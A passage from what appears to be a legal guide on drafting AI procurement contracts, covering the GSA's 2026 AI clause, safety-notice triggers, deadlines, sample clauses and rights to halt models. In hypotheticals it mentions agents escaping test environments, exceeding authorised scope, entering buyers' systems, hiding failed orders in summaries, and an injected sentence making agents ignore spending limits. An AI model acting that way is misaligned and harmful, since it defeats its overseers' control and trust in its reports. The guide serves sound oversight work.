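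The March draft would also have barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies. The ban came out of the government's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It could have stopped a company from vetoing an agency's lawful work halfway through, but developers also write their safeguards as company policies. If an agency had bought Astra under that clause and asked it to attack the agency's own network as a lawful test, OpenAI's limits on cyber functions might have blocked the request. The supplier could then have been in breach because the developer had responded to a threshold crossing as its framework required. GSA later dropped the ban.

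The second draft appeared on 17 June, and suppliers had until 3 August to respond (Federal Register, 2026). GSA had removed the ban on foreign components. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it had also limited what a supplier could owe for *decommissioning* (shutting down a system and removing it) and given suppliers a chance to correct a failure before GSA ended a contract over it. These changes favored suppliers, but the draft still drew more than 75 comments.

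Much of the criticism concerned flow-down. The June draft assigned duties to companies that develop, operate or integrate a model or provide services with it. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties could therefore reach companies with no part in the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may not know which vendors use their models. PSC also asked GSA to phase in the clause and narrow its claims over data and intellectual property. Bruce Andrews of the chip company Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

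GSA issued the final text on 28 September and accepted much of this. A supplier now has to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the AI. GSA also replaced its contested "unbiased AI principles" with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. The clause still overrides suppliers' own commercial terms, a rule they disliked. A federal agency therefore gets these notices whatever the supplier's standard contract provides, while a private buyer would have to negotiate for them.

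The clause took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers could use it earlier. They may also add it to existing contracts. For now it is a "class deviation", an exception to GSA's ordinary purchasing rules that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. A supplier that accepted the clause in October may therefore face a different version later.

### Deadlines in the final clause

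The clause applies when the government buys a system in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. FedScoop reports that the clause expressly covers document and office tools with AI features. It doesn't apply where the model is only incidental to the product, so an agency that buys payroll software with a small chat assistant might receive no notices about the assistant.

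Most of the deadlines in this table come from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), and the seven-day rule comes from FedScoop. The examples are hypothetical.

| Event | Deadline for telling the government | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural limits, increases bias, or makes answers less accurate or truthful | Seven calendar days | An update makes a model easier to talk into harmful requests |
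| An incident affecting the model that may affect government data | 72 hours from discovery, then daily updates until the supplier resolves it | An intruder reads an agency's prompts on the vendor's server |
| A material violation of the clause | 72 hours from actual knowledge | A vendor learns that it trained a product for other customers on agency data |
| A planned material change, such as a new or replacement model | 30 calendar days in advance | A vendor moves its product from one developer's model to another's |
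| Deprecation, when a developer retires a model | Five business days after the developer's notice | A developer announces the last day for an older model |

The seven-day rule is the most useful for a buyer concerned with safety, because it requires notice when safeguards degrade, even if nobody has been harmed. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms contain anything like it. Its weakness is that it covers only a "material change that materially increases" a problem. A supplier whose refusal rate for harmful requests drops from 91% to 86% could decide in good faith that the change isn't material. A private buyer that borrows the rule could replace "material" with a figure.

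Incident notices cover less than they did in June. The second draft required notice of any incident affecting a contractor or third party that handled government data. GSA narrowed this to incidents that affect a model used in the contract and may also affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. Suppliers had a fair point that a large cloud company has many incidents unrelated to a particular agency, but the narrower wording leaves out most cases where the same model misbehaves elsewhere. The Medicare break-in would not have triggered a notice to a US agency using an OpenAI model unless that agency's data was also at risk.

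GSA also reduced duplicate paperwork. Suppliers whose cloud services are approved under FedRAMP, the federal security programme, can use a report they must already file under federal cybersecurity rules, as long as it contains substantially the same information and they send it to the contracting officer at the same time. Private buyers could offer a similar concession, as the "copy us in" term does for safety reports.

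The deprecation rule is useful to buyers who get a model through a vendor. In the Cursor case, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would cut off Cursor's access on 12 November. If an agency had bought Cursor's product under this clause, and if the loss of access counted as a deprecation, Cursor would have had to tell the agency by 4 September, leaving it at least 69 days to prepare. The vendor must also make best efforts to provide access to a successor model. That helps when a developer replaces an old model with a new one, but Cursor was losing access to all of OpenAI's models, so it would have had to find a successor elsewhere.

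The clause has separate rules for emergency changes, which can't wait 30 days. A buyer that borrows only the 30-day rule would have trouble, as the return of Fable 5 shows. Anthropic began restoring the model the day after the government lifted its controls, and some requests now go to Opus 4.8. If that routing counted as adding a model, the 30-day rule would have kept customers waiting until the end of July.

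### Suspension and the cost of leaving

FedScoop quotes the final clause as giving the government the right "to suspend use of the LLM at any time". The June draft had allowed a suspension only until the supplier dealt with performance problems satisfactorily, which implied that there had to be such a problem. Under the final wording, an agency that reads about an AI agent breaking out of its test environment can switch off its own agents immediately, without first proving that they are affected. The government may also run automated assessments of the model for safety, truthfulness and other factors, so it can check the model before switching the agents back on.

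If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failure, the supplier may have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Suppliers can therefore price the risk before they bid. This limit applies only to decommissioning costs, not to every claim a buyer might make.

The clause also makes it easier to move to a fallback. Suppliers must let the government export its data in open or standard formats and must not impose restrictions that materially hinder a move to another service. During a suspension, an agency whose prompts and documents are locked into one vendor's format can't switch quickly, even if it has another model ready.

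### Where the notices may stop

Suppliers successfully argued that obligations should fall on whoever handles the data. That makes sense for privacy, because a developer that never sees an agency's files can't leak them. But the developer is usually the first to know that a model's guardrails have weakened, whether or not it handles anyone's data.

Suppose an agency buys a document tool from a vendor that runs Claude on Amazon's cloud. According to Anthropic's Service Specific Terms, hosting a model there doesn't normally give Anthropic access to the customer's inputs and outputs, except for Covered Models. If Anthropic doesn't handle the agency's data, the vendor may not have to pass the clause on to Anthropic. Anthropic could then learn that an update had weakened the model's safeguards without owing anyone in the supply chain a notice under the clause. The vendor would still have to notify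 the government within seven days, but it might not know there was anything to report.

Legal 500 advises suppliers to update their agreements with model providers to get what they need to comply. This is good advice for a vendor with bargaining power, but a small vendor that accepted Anthropic's standard terms online would be promising the government notices that it has no contractual right to receive itself. A buyer outside government can avoid the same gap by placing data duties on whoever handles the data and safety-notice duties on whoever controls the model or its safeguards.

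The clause also doesn't single out threshold crossings. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it added safeguards and didn't weaken any, so the seven-day rule would not have applied. A framework deviation would require a notice only if it led to one of the listed changes or incidents. A skipped test might not, even though the agency would learn something important about the developer from it.

### Model clauses for other buyers

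The European Commission supports model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for other systems, and a commentary. The full version follows the structure of the AI Act. If the supplier has reason to think that the system no longer meets the clauses, it must correct the fault immediately and inform the public body. The system must also be designed so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

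These clauses suit a system with a defined purpose, such as one that helps a city decide on benefit claims. But like Article 20 of the AI Act, they would probably not require notice when a system crosses a threshold but still works as before. The clauses also leave liability and payment to the main contract. If a city attached them to a supplier's standard terms, the supplier would owe the city strong duties, but its liability cap would still limit what the city could recover for a breach.

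Other groups also publish texts that buyers can start from. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has model clauses for government buyers, and the Society for Computers and Law has a set written mainly for English law. The Intellectual Property Owners Association released a toolkit in July 2026. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local US public agencies, offers a vendor agreement and a fact sheet on which vendors describe their AI systems. A small town without a technology lawyer could use the fact sheet as a first draft of its written questions. Whichever text a buyer chooses, it should check whether the notice duty covers events at the model's developer or only faults in the purchased system.

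| Text | Notice trigger | Deadline | Right to halt | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Services Agreement (May 2025) | An update that materially reduces functionality; a suspension | None for updates; reasonable efforts to warn before a suspension | OpenAI may suspend if the law requires it, the customer breaks the agreement, or the customer's use creates an emergency | The customer may leave on 30 days' notice after such an update, if it decides within five business days |
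| Anthropic's Commercial Terms | A suspension | Reasonable efforts, with no number of days | Anthropic may suspend on several grounds, including higher costs | No liability for a suspension; the customer may leave at any time |
| GSA clause (September 2026) | Weakened guardrails, worse performance, incidents, violations, model changes and deprecations | Seven days, 72 hours, 30 days in advance or five business days, depending on the event | The government may suspend use at any time | Termination for cause, with decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order |
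| EU model clauses, high-risk version (2025) | Reason to think that the system no longer meets the clauses | No number of days; the supplier must correct the fault immediately | The people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it | Immediate correction; the main contract governs liability |

A private buyer starting from these texts would do best to borrow the GSA clause's deadlines and right to suspend, since both are specific and large suppliers have already had to consider them. The buyer would need to add threshold crossings and framework deviations as separate triggers, because none of the four texts names them. If a supplier objects that no other customer asks for this, the buyer can point to the seven-day rule, under which government suppliers already need a way to learn of changes in the model's safeguards and report them.

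## Drafting the duty to notify

Suppliers' standard terms rarely require them to report safety events, so a buyer that wants notices will usually have to write the duty itself. The clause has to settle:

- which events trigger a notice;
- what the supplier must know before the clock starts;
- how long it then has;
- who receives the notice;
- what the first notice contains;
- when updates follow;
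- what the closing report covers;
- who may see all this.

The trigger needs the most work, because a supplier owes nothing under the rest of the clause until an event meets it. For example, a pharmacy chain whose AI agent reorders stock every night without anyone checking the orders could define the trigger in four ways. Each has a weakness that a supplier could exploit or run into by accident.

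### A trigger based on the developer's framework

The easiest trigger to write uses the developer's own thresholds. The supplier must notify the buyer when the developer finds that a model has reached one. The developer already runs the tests and records the decision, so the duty adds little work.

But the developer can rewrite its thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned automating entry-level AI research. Two weeks later a new version of the policy took effect, and the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets no threshold of that name. If a contract signed in January had required notice when a model "reaches AI R&D-4", the parties would have had to argue about what that now meant.

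The threshold that replaced it changed in April and again in July. The July text settled a case that had come up in discussion. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A developer can also become less sure that a model is below a threshold without finding that the model has crossed it. When Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6, it said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A clause that covers only models that "have crossed" a threshold would not require notice in such a case. The buyer can extend the clause to models for which the developer "cannot rule out" a crossing.

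Even then, no framework threshold would cover an everyday error, such as the pharmacy's agent ordering ten times too much insulin.

### A trigger based on a test result

A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument. The pharmacy could require notice if the model refuses fewer than 90% of the harmful requests in an agreed test. The contract should also require enough requests per test, because small tests produce more false alarms. Suppose the model's true refusal rate is a steady 92%. In a test with 200 requests, chance alone will push the result below 90% about one time in eight. If the developer runs the test every month, the pharmacy has about a four in five chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With 2,000 requests, the chance of a false alarm in any one test falls below one in a thousand.

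*AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from ThoughtRiver, which sells contract-review software, suggests a compromise on performance promises that could be adapted for a notice clause. The buyer gains rights if performance, measured over a statistically significant sample, falls below the documented benchmark by more than, for example, 10%. The contract should specify whether that means 10% of the benchmark or ten percentage points. If the benchmark is a 2% error rate, the limit would be 2.2% under the first reading and 12% under the second.

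A more serious problem is that tests go out of date. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them first. A contract schedule that the parties review once a year would fall behind even faster. A test also can't measure further gains in a model's abilities once the model reaches the top score, as Astra did on one cyber test.

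Developers may also choose a measure that buyers can't check. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed basing industry-wide capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

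The contract should name each test and describe what it measures. If the developer replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions side by side once so that the parties can set an equivalent limit on the new one.

### A trigger based on an outside finding

A buyer may trust a regulator or an independent evaluator more than the developer, and can tie the duty to notify to an outside party's judgment. *Contract Architecture*, an article by the US law firm Ward and Smith, recommends a trigger based on the system's legal classification. The vendor would have to tell the customer if a change in the system or the law made the system legally "high-risk", and the customer could then end the contract.

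Outside bodies are often slow. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart, and each describes the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a weakened safeguard might not appear in one for seven months. Anthropic's policy requires external review of these reports only in limited circumstances, and Anthropic asks any reviewers to comment within another 30 days, so an outside finding could come eight months after the safeguard was weakened. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy doesn't entitle customers to a copy of the result.

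A buyer can get notice sooner by requiring it when an authority opens an investigation rather than when the investigation concludes. ThoughtRiver's sample clause does this. The buyer should also list the evaluators whose findings trigger the duty to notify. Otherwise the supplier might owe a notice every time someone posts that they got past a model's filters.

### A trigger based on the buyer's own use

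The fourth option requires notice of anything that affects what the buyer does with the model. It covers the insulin orders, and it still applies after the developer rewrites its framework or replaces its tests.

Its weakness is that the effect may become visible too late. If the pharmacy's agent began to hide failed orders in its nightly summary, staff might not find out until the monthly stock count. The supplier might never find out, because it doesn't know what a normal order looks like.

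The clause should cover changes that are likely to have an effect, as well as effects already observed. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues), a set of model terms written for customers, takes this approach. The supplier must give written notice before making a change that is reasonably likely to cause a material degradation in accuracy or service. The customer may then stay on the old version or end the affected part of the contract without penalty. The buyer should attach a description of its uses to the contract, because the supplier needs it to predict these effects.

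Bridge and colleagues also let the customer keep a particular model version for at least twelve months, followed by 90 days' notice before the supplier withdraws it. This reduces surprises. But if the right covers only the model's weights, the supplier could still change the agent's behavior by putting a new filter in front of the model.

### Using all four

The four triggers fail in different ways, so a buyer with a lot at stake should include them all and require notice when any one is met.

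| Trigger | How it fails | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's framework | The developer rewrites the threshold, or never quite finds that the model has crossed it | Fix the version; include cases the developer cannot rule out |
| A test result | The test goes out of date, or a small sample gives false alarms | Describe what the test measures; set a sample size and a way to replace the test |
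| An outside finding | The outside body takes months | Require notice when an investigation opens; list the bodies that count |
| Effect on the buyer's use | Nobody sees the effect until it has done damage | Cover likely effects; attach a list of uses |

A buyer with simpler needs can leave out some of these triggers. If the pharmacy used AI only to draft posters, the fourth trigger would probably be enough.

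### Fixing the framework's version

If a clause refers to "the developer's safety framework, as updated", the developer can change the buyer's rights by editing the framework. The contract should state the framework's title, version and date, and include a copy, because a web address isn't enough. ConductAtlas compared the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on 21 July and 11 August 2026 and found that only a link promoting an unrelated article had changed. The service stores each copy with a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash will almost certainly change. A buyer can do the same, but should hash the framework document itself, because a hash of the whole web page would change with every new link.

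The drawback of fixing the version is that the developer will stop testing against thresholds it has abandoned. If the contract still used AI R&D-4, Anthropic might have no current result to report. The contract should therefore also require notice of amendments. If an amendment removes a threshold, the supplier should report against the nearest replacement and explain how the two differ.

The notice should include a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts. Anthropic's policy page has comparisons for several small revisions but lists none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. If a rewrite is too extensive for a readable marked-up copy, the supplier can send a table showing what happened to each old commitment.

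If the contract fixes a version, conduct that follows a later amendment shouldn't count as a deviation indefinitely. Once the buyer has had notice of a new version and time to object or leave, it makes sense to judge the developer's conduct by that version.

### What the supplier must know before the clock starts

Buyers tend to negotiate over the number of hours, but the words that start the clock can make a much bigger difference. Contracts commonly use four standards:

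- *Suspicion* means reasonable grounds to think that an event may have happened.
- *Discovery* means finding out about it. Some contracts also count what the supplier would have found with reasonable care.
- *Actual knowledge* means that a person whose knowledge counts really does know.
- *Determination* means that someone with authority has made a decision.

The meanings vary between contracts and legal systems, so the buyer should define whichever word it uses.

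Suppose a test result on day 0 suggests that a model has reached a threshold. The developer's specialists confirm this on day 12, its governance committee decides on day 20, and the company publishes the finding on day 30. With reasonable care, the specialists could have repeated the test and confirmed the result by day 5. The supplier, which is also the developer, has 72 hours to notify the buyer.

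| Standard | Clock starts | Notice due | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Day 0 | Day 3 | 27 days |
| Discovery, counting what reasonable care would have found | Day 5 | Day 8 | 22 days |
| Discovery, counting only what the supplier found | Day 12 | Day 15 | 15 days |
| Actual knowledge | Day 12 | Day 15 | 15 days |
| Determination | Day 20 | Day 23 | 7 days |

The same deadline can therefore fall on four different days, almost three weeks apart.

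Bridge and colleagues' terms for security incidents show how easily a buyer can overlook when the notice period starts. Their opening position requires the supplier to give notice within 24 hours of discovering any "actual or reasonably suspected" incident. Their fallback allows 72 hours from the supplier's "confirmation" of the event. If the supplier suspects an incident on day 0 and confirms it on day 12, notice is due on day 1 under the opening position and on day 15 under the fallback. A buyer that compares only the 24 and 72 hours may expect the fallback to delay notice by two days rather than 14. Bridge and colleagues advise any buyer that accepts the fallback to require a preliminary notice as soon as the supplier suspects an event, which would recover most of the lost time.

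"Determination" can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses "determined" for the finding of 7 August that Astra "may" have critical cyber capabilities, though OpenAI did not rate the model Critical until 1 September. A supplier required to give notice within 72 hours of "determination" could count from either date, so the notice could be due on 10 August or on 4 September, the day after Astra's release. The contract can avoid this by defining "determination" to include a finding that a model *may* have reached a threshold.

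The start of the notice period also should not depend on a particular committee. In November OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. If a contract starts the period when that group decides, and the group never considers the matter, the period never starts. A safer contract starts it at the earliest of several events, such as confirmation by the developer's specialists, a decision by anyone with authority, or new restrictions on the model because of the finding.

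The contract also has to specify whose knowledge starts the notice period. If only executives' knowledge counts, a supplier gains time whenever its staff are slow to tell them. The buyer can also count the knowledge of anyone responsible for safety, security or running the service. A supplier that didn't build the model may learn of the finding only when the developer publishes it on day 30. Its notice would then be due on day 33, unless the developer had a duty to tell the supplier sooner.

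### Matching the standard and deadline to the event

Requiring notice as soon as the supplier suspects a crossing gives the buyer the earliest warning, but it isn't always the best standard. Many worrying test results disappear when someone repeats the test. If four out of five do, the buyer will receive five notices for every real threshold crossing. Testers may also hesitate to record a doubtful result if they know it starts a legal deadline.

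Suspicion is a sensible trigger for notice of events where the buyer can protect itself immediately, such as a model entering its systems or an agent exceeding its instructions. For most threshold crossings, notice on confirmation is early enough, unless the developer has already begun to restrict a model the buyer uses.

ThoughtRiver's guide varies the deadline in a similar way. Its buyer's version gives the supplier 24 hours to give notice after "becoming aware" of a security breach, a materially inaccurate output that someone may rely on, or a regulatory investigation. Its compromise version keeps 24 hours for breaches but allows 48 to 72 hours for accuracy problems, which may take time to confirm, and five business days for regulatory matters. ThoughtRiver warns against using "reasonable time" without defining it.

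Bridge and colleagues argue that suppliers should give notice within 24 hours, partly because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. That period generally starts when the company itself becomes aware of the breach, so a late notice from the supplier doesn't necessarily make the company's report late. A better reason to insist on 24 hours is that a late notice leaves the people whose data leaked unprotected for longer.

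The contract should also specify whether the notice period is counted in hours or business days, because the two can differ over a weekend. If a supplier confirms an event at 5pm on a Friday, 72 hours end at 5pm on Monday, but three business days end on Wednesday.

### How many notices a buyer can handle

Suppose the pharmacy chain has ten AI suppliers, and the two people who handle their notices have a combined 50 hours a month for the work. An urgent notice takes about eight hours, because they have to find every system that uses the model, restrict it and test the result, so they can handle six a month. If each supplier sends two notices a month and marks both urgent, the work will take 160 hours. If only two of the 20 notices are urgent and the other 18 take half an hour each, it will take 25 hours.

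Severity tiers make this possible, but the contract has to define them by facts, because a supplier that can choose between "serious" and "moderate" has a reason to choose "moderate". The pharmacy could define an event as urgent if it may stop an unattended process, weaken a safeguard it relies on, or expose the pharmacy's systems or data. Planned changes and most threshold crossings would go in a second tier with a longer deadline, and everything else in a quarterly report. If new facts move an event into a higher tier, the shorter deadline should start when the supplier learns those facts.

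A supplier that faces a penalty for late notices but not for useless ones will probably report everything. The contract can discourage this by requiring each notice to identify the buyer's affected service and recommend an action, so a post on a general status page wouldn't count.

If six of the pharmacy's ten suppliers use the same model, a single problem with it will lead to six notices in slightly different words. Each notice should carry the developer's reference number for the problem, so that staff can see that all six are about the same one.

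### Who receives the notice and what it contains

The notice should go to a role, such as the duty security manager, at an address that staff monitor every day. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal sat in an inbox for tips for most of a day. For urgent events, the supplier should also keep telephoning until someone acknowledges the notice. The buyer has to keep its contact details up to date and can ask for a test notice twice a year to check that they work.

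A notice is useful only if the recipient knows what to do with it. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends that customers name an owner for each supplier relationship, set escalation paths, and write plans for AI incidents and test them. The pharmacy's plan could be as short as one page listing who may switch off the ordering agent and how the branches would then order by phone.

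The first notice should be short enough for the supplier to write within hours. It should say what happened or may have happened, which model and version were involved, when the event began and when the supplier first suspected it. It should also say whether the event affects the buyer's systems, what the supplier has done, what the buyer should do now and when the next update will arrive. The contract should let the supplier answer "unknown" to any of these, so that it has no excuse to wait for complete facts.

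The supplier should send updates at fixed times as well as when something changes, because otherwise the buyer can't tell whether silence means there is no news or the supplier has forgotten. Daily updates suit an urgent event until the supplier has contained it, and weekly updates are enough after that.

The closing report should explain the cause, how long the problem lasted, which of the buyer's services it affected, what the supplier changed and how it tested the repair. It should also list the records the supplier searched and those it didn't. ThoughtRiver's sample clause requires a root-cause analysis within ten business days. That is realistic for a faulty update, but a supplier that has to search months of agent logs will need longer. Starting the ten days once the supplier has contained the event, and allowing an interim report, would avoid a rushed and possibly wrong explanation.

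### When early notice could do harm

Notifying customers early can cause harm. If a supplier finds that a sentence in a product description makes ordering agents ignore their spending limits, and sends that sentence to 5,000 customers before it has a fix, some of them may misuse it or pass it on. Early notice can also alert a criminal whom the police are watching. A false alarm about a popular model could send thousands of customers to the same fallback at once and overload it.

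People who work in software security have long dealt with the first of these problems through *coordinated disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, before publishing the details. For widely used software, the maker may also warn some large operators in confidence before the fix is public.

A notice clause can work in similar stages. In the first notice, the supplier tells affected buyers which function has a problem and how to protect themselves. The pharmacy can follow the instruction "require approval for all orders above £500" without knowing the dangerous sentence. After the repair, the supplier explains the cause and how buyers can check whether anyone exploited the flaw, and publication follows.

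Even a limited warning can give an attacker a clue, so a supplier that can repair the flaw within a few hours could reasonably do so first and send the notice immediately afterwards, as long as it still meets the deadline. The contract should limit how long the supplier can withhold technical details, because some flaws in AI models may never be fully repaired. A supplier should never use this exception to hide an intrusion from the organisation whose systems a model entered.

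In return, the buyer should keep the details confidential until the supplier publishes them. It should still be allowed to share them with its auditors, insurers and regulators, the contractors who run its systems, and customers who need to protect themselves.

### Sample wording for the buyer's opening position

This version assumes that the supplier is also the developer. A lawyer should adapt it to the law that governs the contract.

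1. "Covered Model" means every model that handles the Buyer's requests, including any model to which the Supplier redirects them. "Framework" means the document attached as Schedule 1, in the version and with the effective date stated there.
2. The Supplier shall notify the Buyer if:
   - (a) its staff have confirmed, or cannot rule out, that a Covered Model has reached a threshold in the Framework;
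   - (b) it has failed to do something that the Framework says it will do;
   - (c) a Covered Model has missed a limit on a test in Schedule 2;
   - (d) a public authority, or an evaluator named in Schedule 3, has begun to investigate the safety of a Covered Model or has made an adverse finding about it;
   - (e) a change, fault or restriction is likely to alter a use listed in Schedule 4 or weaken a safeguard that protects it;
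   - (f) any of its models has entered the Buyer's systems without permission, or a Covered Model has exceeded its authorised scope elsewhere in a way that could recur in a use listed in Schedule 4.
3. An event is Urgent if it falls under 2(f), or if it may stop a use that Schedule 4 marks as unattended or weaken a safeguard that protects such a use.
4. For Urgent events, the Supplier shall give notice within 24 hours after anyone responsible for safety, security or operations first reasonably suspects the event. For other events, it shall give notice within 72 hours after such a person first knows of the event, whether or not the Supplier has made a formal decision. It shall give 30 days' notice of planned changes.
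5. The Supplier shall send notices to the contacts in Schedule 5. For Urgent events it shall also telephone until a person acknowledges the notice. A general bulletin does not count as notice.
6. The first notice shall contain the information listed in Schedule 6, as far as the Supplier knows it. The Supplier shall not delay a notice because information is missing.
7. The Supplier shall send daily updates on an Urgent event until it has contained the event, and weekly updates after that. It shall send a closing report within ten business days after containment, or an interim report if its investigation is still running.
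8. The Supplier may withhold technical details that would help an attacker until it has repaired the weakness, but for no more than 30 days. It shall not withhold the existence of the event, the uses affected or the steps the Buyer should take.
9. The Buyer shall keep unpublished details confidential. It may share them with its contractors, auditors, insurers and regulators, and with customers who need them to protect themselves.
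10. The Supplier shall give the Buyer 30 days' notice of any amendment to the Framework, with a comparison of the two texts. Until that period ends, the version in Schedule 1 applies to 2(b). That version continues to apply to 2(a) until the Buyer accepts the new one in writing. If the Supplier no longer assesses a threshold in that version, it shall report against the closest replacement and explain the difference.

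### Sample wording for a fallback position

1. The Supplier shall notify the Buyer if:
   - (a) it determines that a Covered Model has reached, or may have reached, a threshold in its current Framework;
   - (b) it expects a change or restriction to materially affect a use listed in Schedule 4;
   - (c) a Covered Model misses a limit in Schedule 2 on two consecutive tests;
   - (d) a public authority orders it to restrict or withdraw a Covered Model;
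   - (e) one of its models enters the Buyer's systems without permission, or a Covered Model exceeds its authorised scope while working for the Buyer.
2. For events under 1(e), the Supplier shall send a preliminary notice within 24 hours after it reasonably suspects the event, and the confirmed facts within 72 hours after it confirms the event. For other events, it shall give notice within five business days after its head of safety, or that person's deputy, has actual knowledge of them.
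3. The Supplier shall send weekly updates on events under 1(e) and a summary of the cause within 30 days after containment.
4. The Supplier may withhold technical details that would help an attacker for up to 90 days, but not the steps the Buyer should take.
5. The Supplier shall tell the Buyer about any amendment to the Framework within five business days after publishing it, and shall summarise any threshold or commitment that it has removed or weakened.
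6. Paragraphs 5 and 9 of the opening position apply. For this purpose, events under 1(e) are Urgent.

Under the fallback, the buyer loses notice of deviations from the framework, of investigations that haven't led to an order, and of misbehaviour elsewhere. The last of these losses is the most serious for a buyer with unattended agents, so the pharmacy could offer to give up the test limits in exchange for keeping that notice. The buyer should concede the preliminary notice in paragraph 2 last, because without it a supplier could spend weeks confirming an intrusion before the 72 hours began.

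## Drafting the right and the duty to halt

Either the buyer or the supplier may need to stop a model after a warning about it. Many contracts cover both cases in one "suspension" clause, which leaves unclear who may stop what and who pays. *AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (National Law Review, 2025), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that ordinary rights to suspend or terminate are unlikely to be clear enough once an AI system starts to misbehave. Three separate terms are safer: the buyer's right to stop using the service without penalty, the supplier's duty to stop providing it when an agreed condition is met, and the supplier's right to stop providing it on its own judgement.

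Take a parcel carrier that pays $2.4 million a year for a model. Its AI agents answer customers' messages, rebook failed deliveries and issue refunds, mostly without supervision. The three terms could work like this:

| | Buyer's right to stop | Supplier's duty to stop | Supplier's right to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any reason, but fee relief only for listed events | A listed fact, such as an agent exceeding its scope in the carrier's systems | A reasonable belief that continued use could cause serious harm |
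| Who decides | The carrier's duty manager | Nobody; the supplier must act once it knows the fact | A named safety officer at the supplier |
| Notice | A message on the same day | At once, by telephone | Before the halt if that is safe, otherwise within two hours |
| Scope | The carrier's own use | The service to the carrier | Every customer the risk affects |
| Payment | No fees for the affected service after a listed event | No fees | No fees, but no service-level penalties either |
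| Restart | The carrier decides | The supplier shows that it has fixed the cause, and the carrier agrees | The supplier decides when to offer the model again, and the carrier decides when to use it |

### The buyer's right to stop

Most contracts don't oblige a customer to use a service, so the carrier could switch off its agents now, but it would still have to pay for them. The US government's clause lets agencies suspend use at any time, and a private buyer can ask for the same. But a supplier will resist if every stop also ends the fees, because the carrier could then claim a safety concern just to avoid paying in months when it has fewer parcels to deliver, such as January. A fair compromise lets the buyer stop for any reason but excuses it from fees only after an event listed in the contract.

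The buyer's own suspicion is the hardest event to define. If the agents start refunding parcels that arrived safely, the carrier should stop them within minutes, before anyone knows whether the model or the carrier's own software is at fault. Under the sample wording, a reasonable suspicion entitles the buyer to ten days of fee relief, and any further relief requires evidence. If the suspicion is wrong, the supplier loses about $66,000.

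The person who notices the problem also needs authority to act. *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to pause the line. The carrier could likewise authorize its night-shift supervisor to pause the agents.

Some failures happen too fast for even that supervisor to stop. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A contract can therefore provide for an automatic *circuit breaker*, a control that interrupts an AI system when it passes a set limit. The carrier might block its agents from issuing refunds once refunds exceed $20,000 in an hour. If the limit is so low that the breaker trips every busy Monday, staff will probably learn to reset it without checking why it tripped.

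The sample wording here uses the definitions and schedules in the opening position for the notice clause.

1. The Buyer may stop using a Covered Model, or any function of it, at any time. If the Buyer asks, the Supplier shall disable the Buyer's access or an agent's permissions within one hour.
2. A stop is a Protected Stop if:
   - (a) the Supplier has given notice of an Urgent event that affects the Buyer's use;
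   - (b) the Covered Model has missed a limit in Schedule 2;
   - (c) a law or a public authority requires the Buyer to stop; or
   - (d) the Buyer reasonably suspects that the Covered Model has exceeded its authorised scope in the Buyer's systems.
3. The Buyer owes no fee or suspension charge for the affected service during a Protected Stop. Relief under 2(d) ends after ten days unless evidence supports the suspicion.
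4. The Buyer decides when to resume. Relief ends five business days after the Supplier has shown that it has fixed the cause and has restored the Buyer's access.

### The supplier's duty to stop

A buyer may want the supplier to promise to shut down a dangerous model altogether. A supplier that developed the model and serves many customers with it will almost never agree. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" when the government ordered it to cut off access. If a carrier could switch off a model like that, hospitals and rival carriers would lose it too. Keeping its promise to the carrier would make the developer break its promises to those other customers. Different customers might also set conflicting shutdown conditions, and some would have a commercial reason to invoke them.

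A single buyer can realistically obtain several narrower promises:

- The supplier stops the service to that buyer, or removes an agent's tools, when a listed event occurs.
- The supplier moves the buyer to another model that the buyer has already approved.
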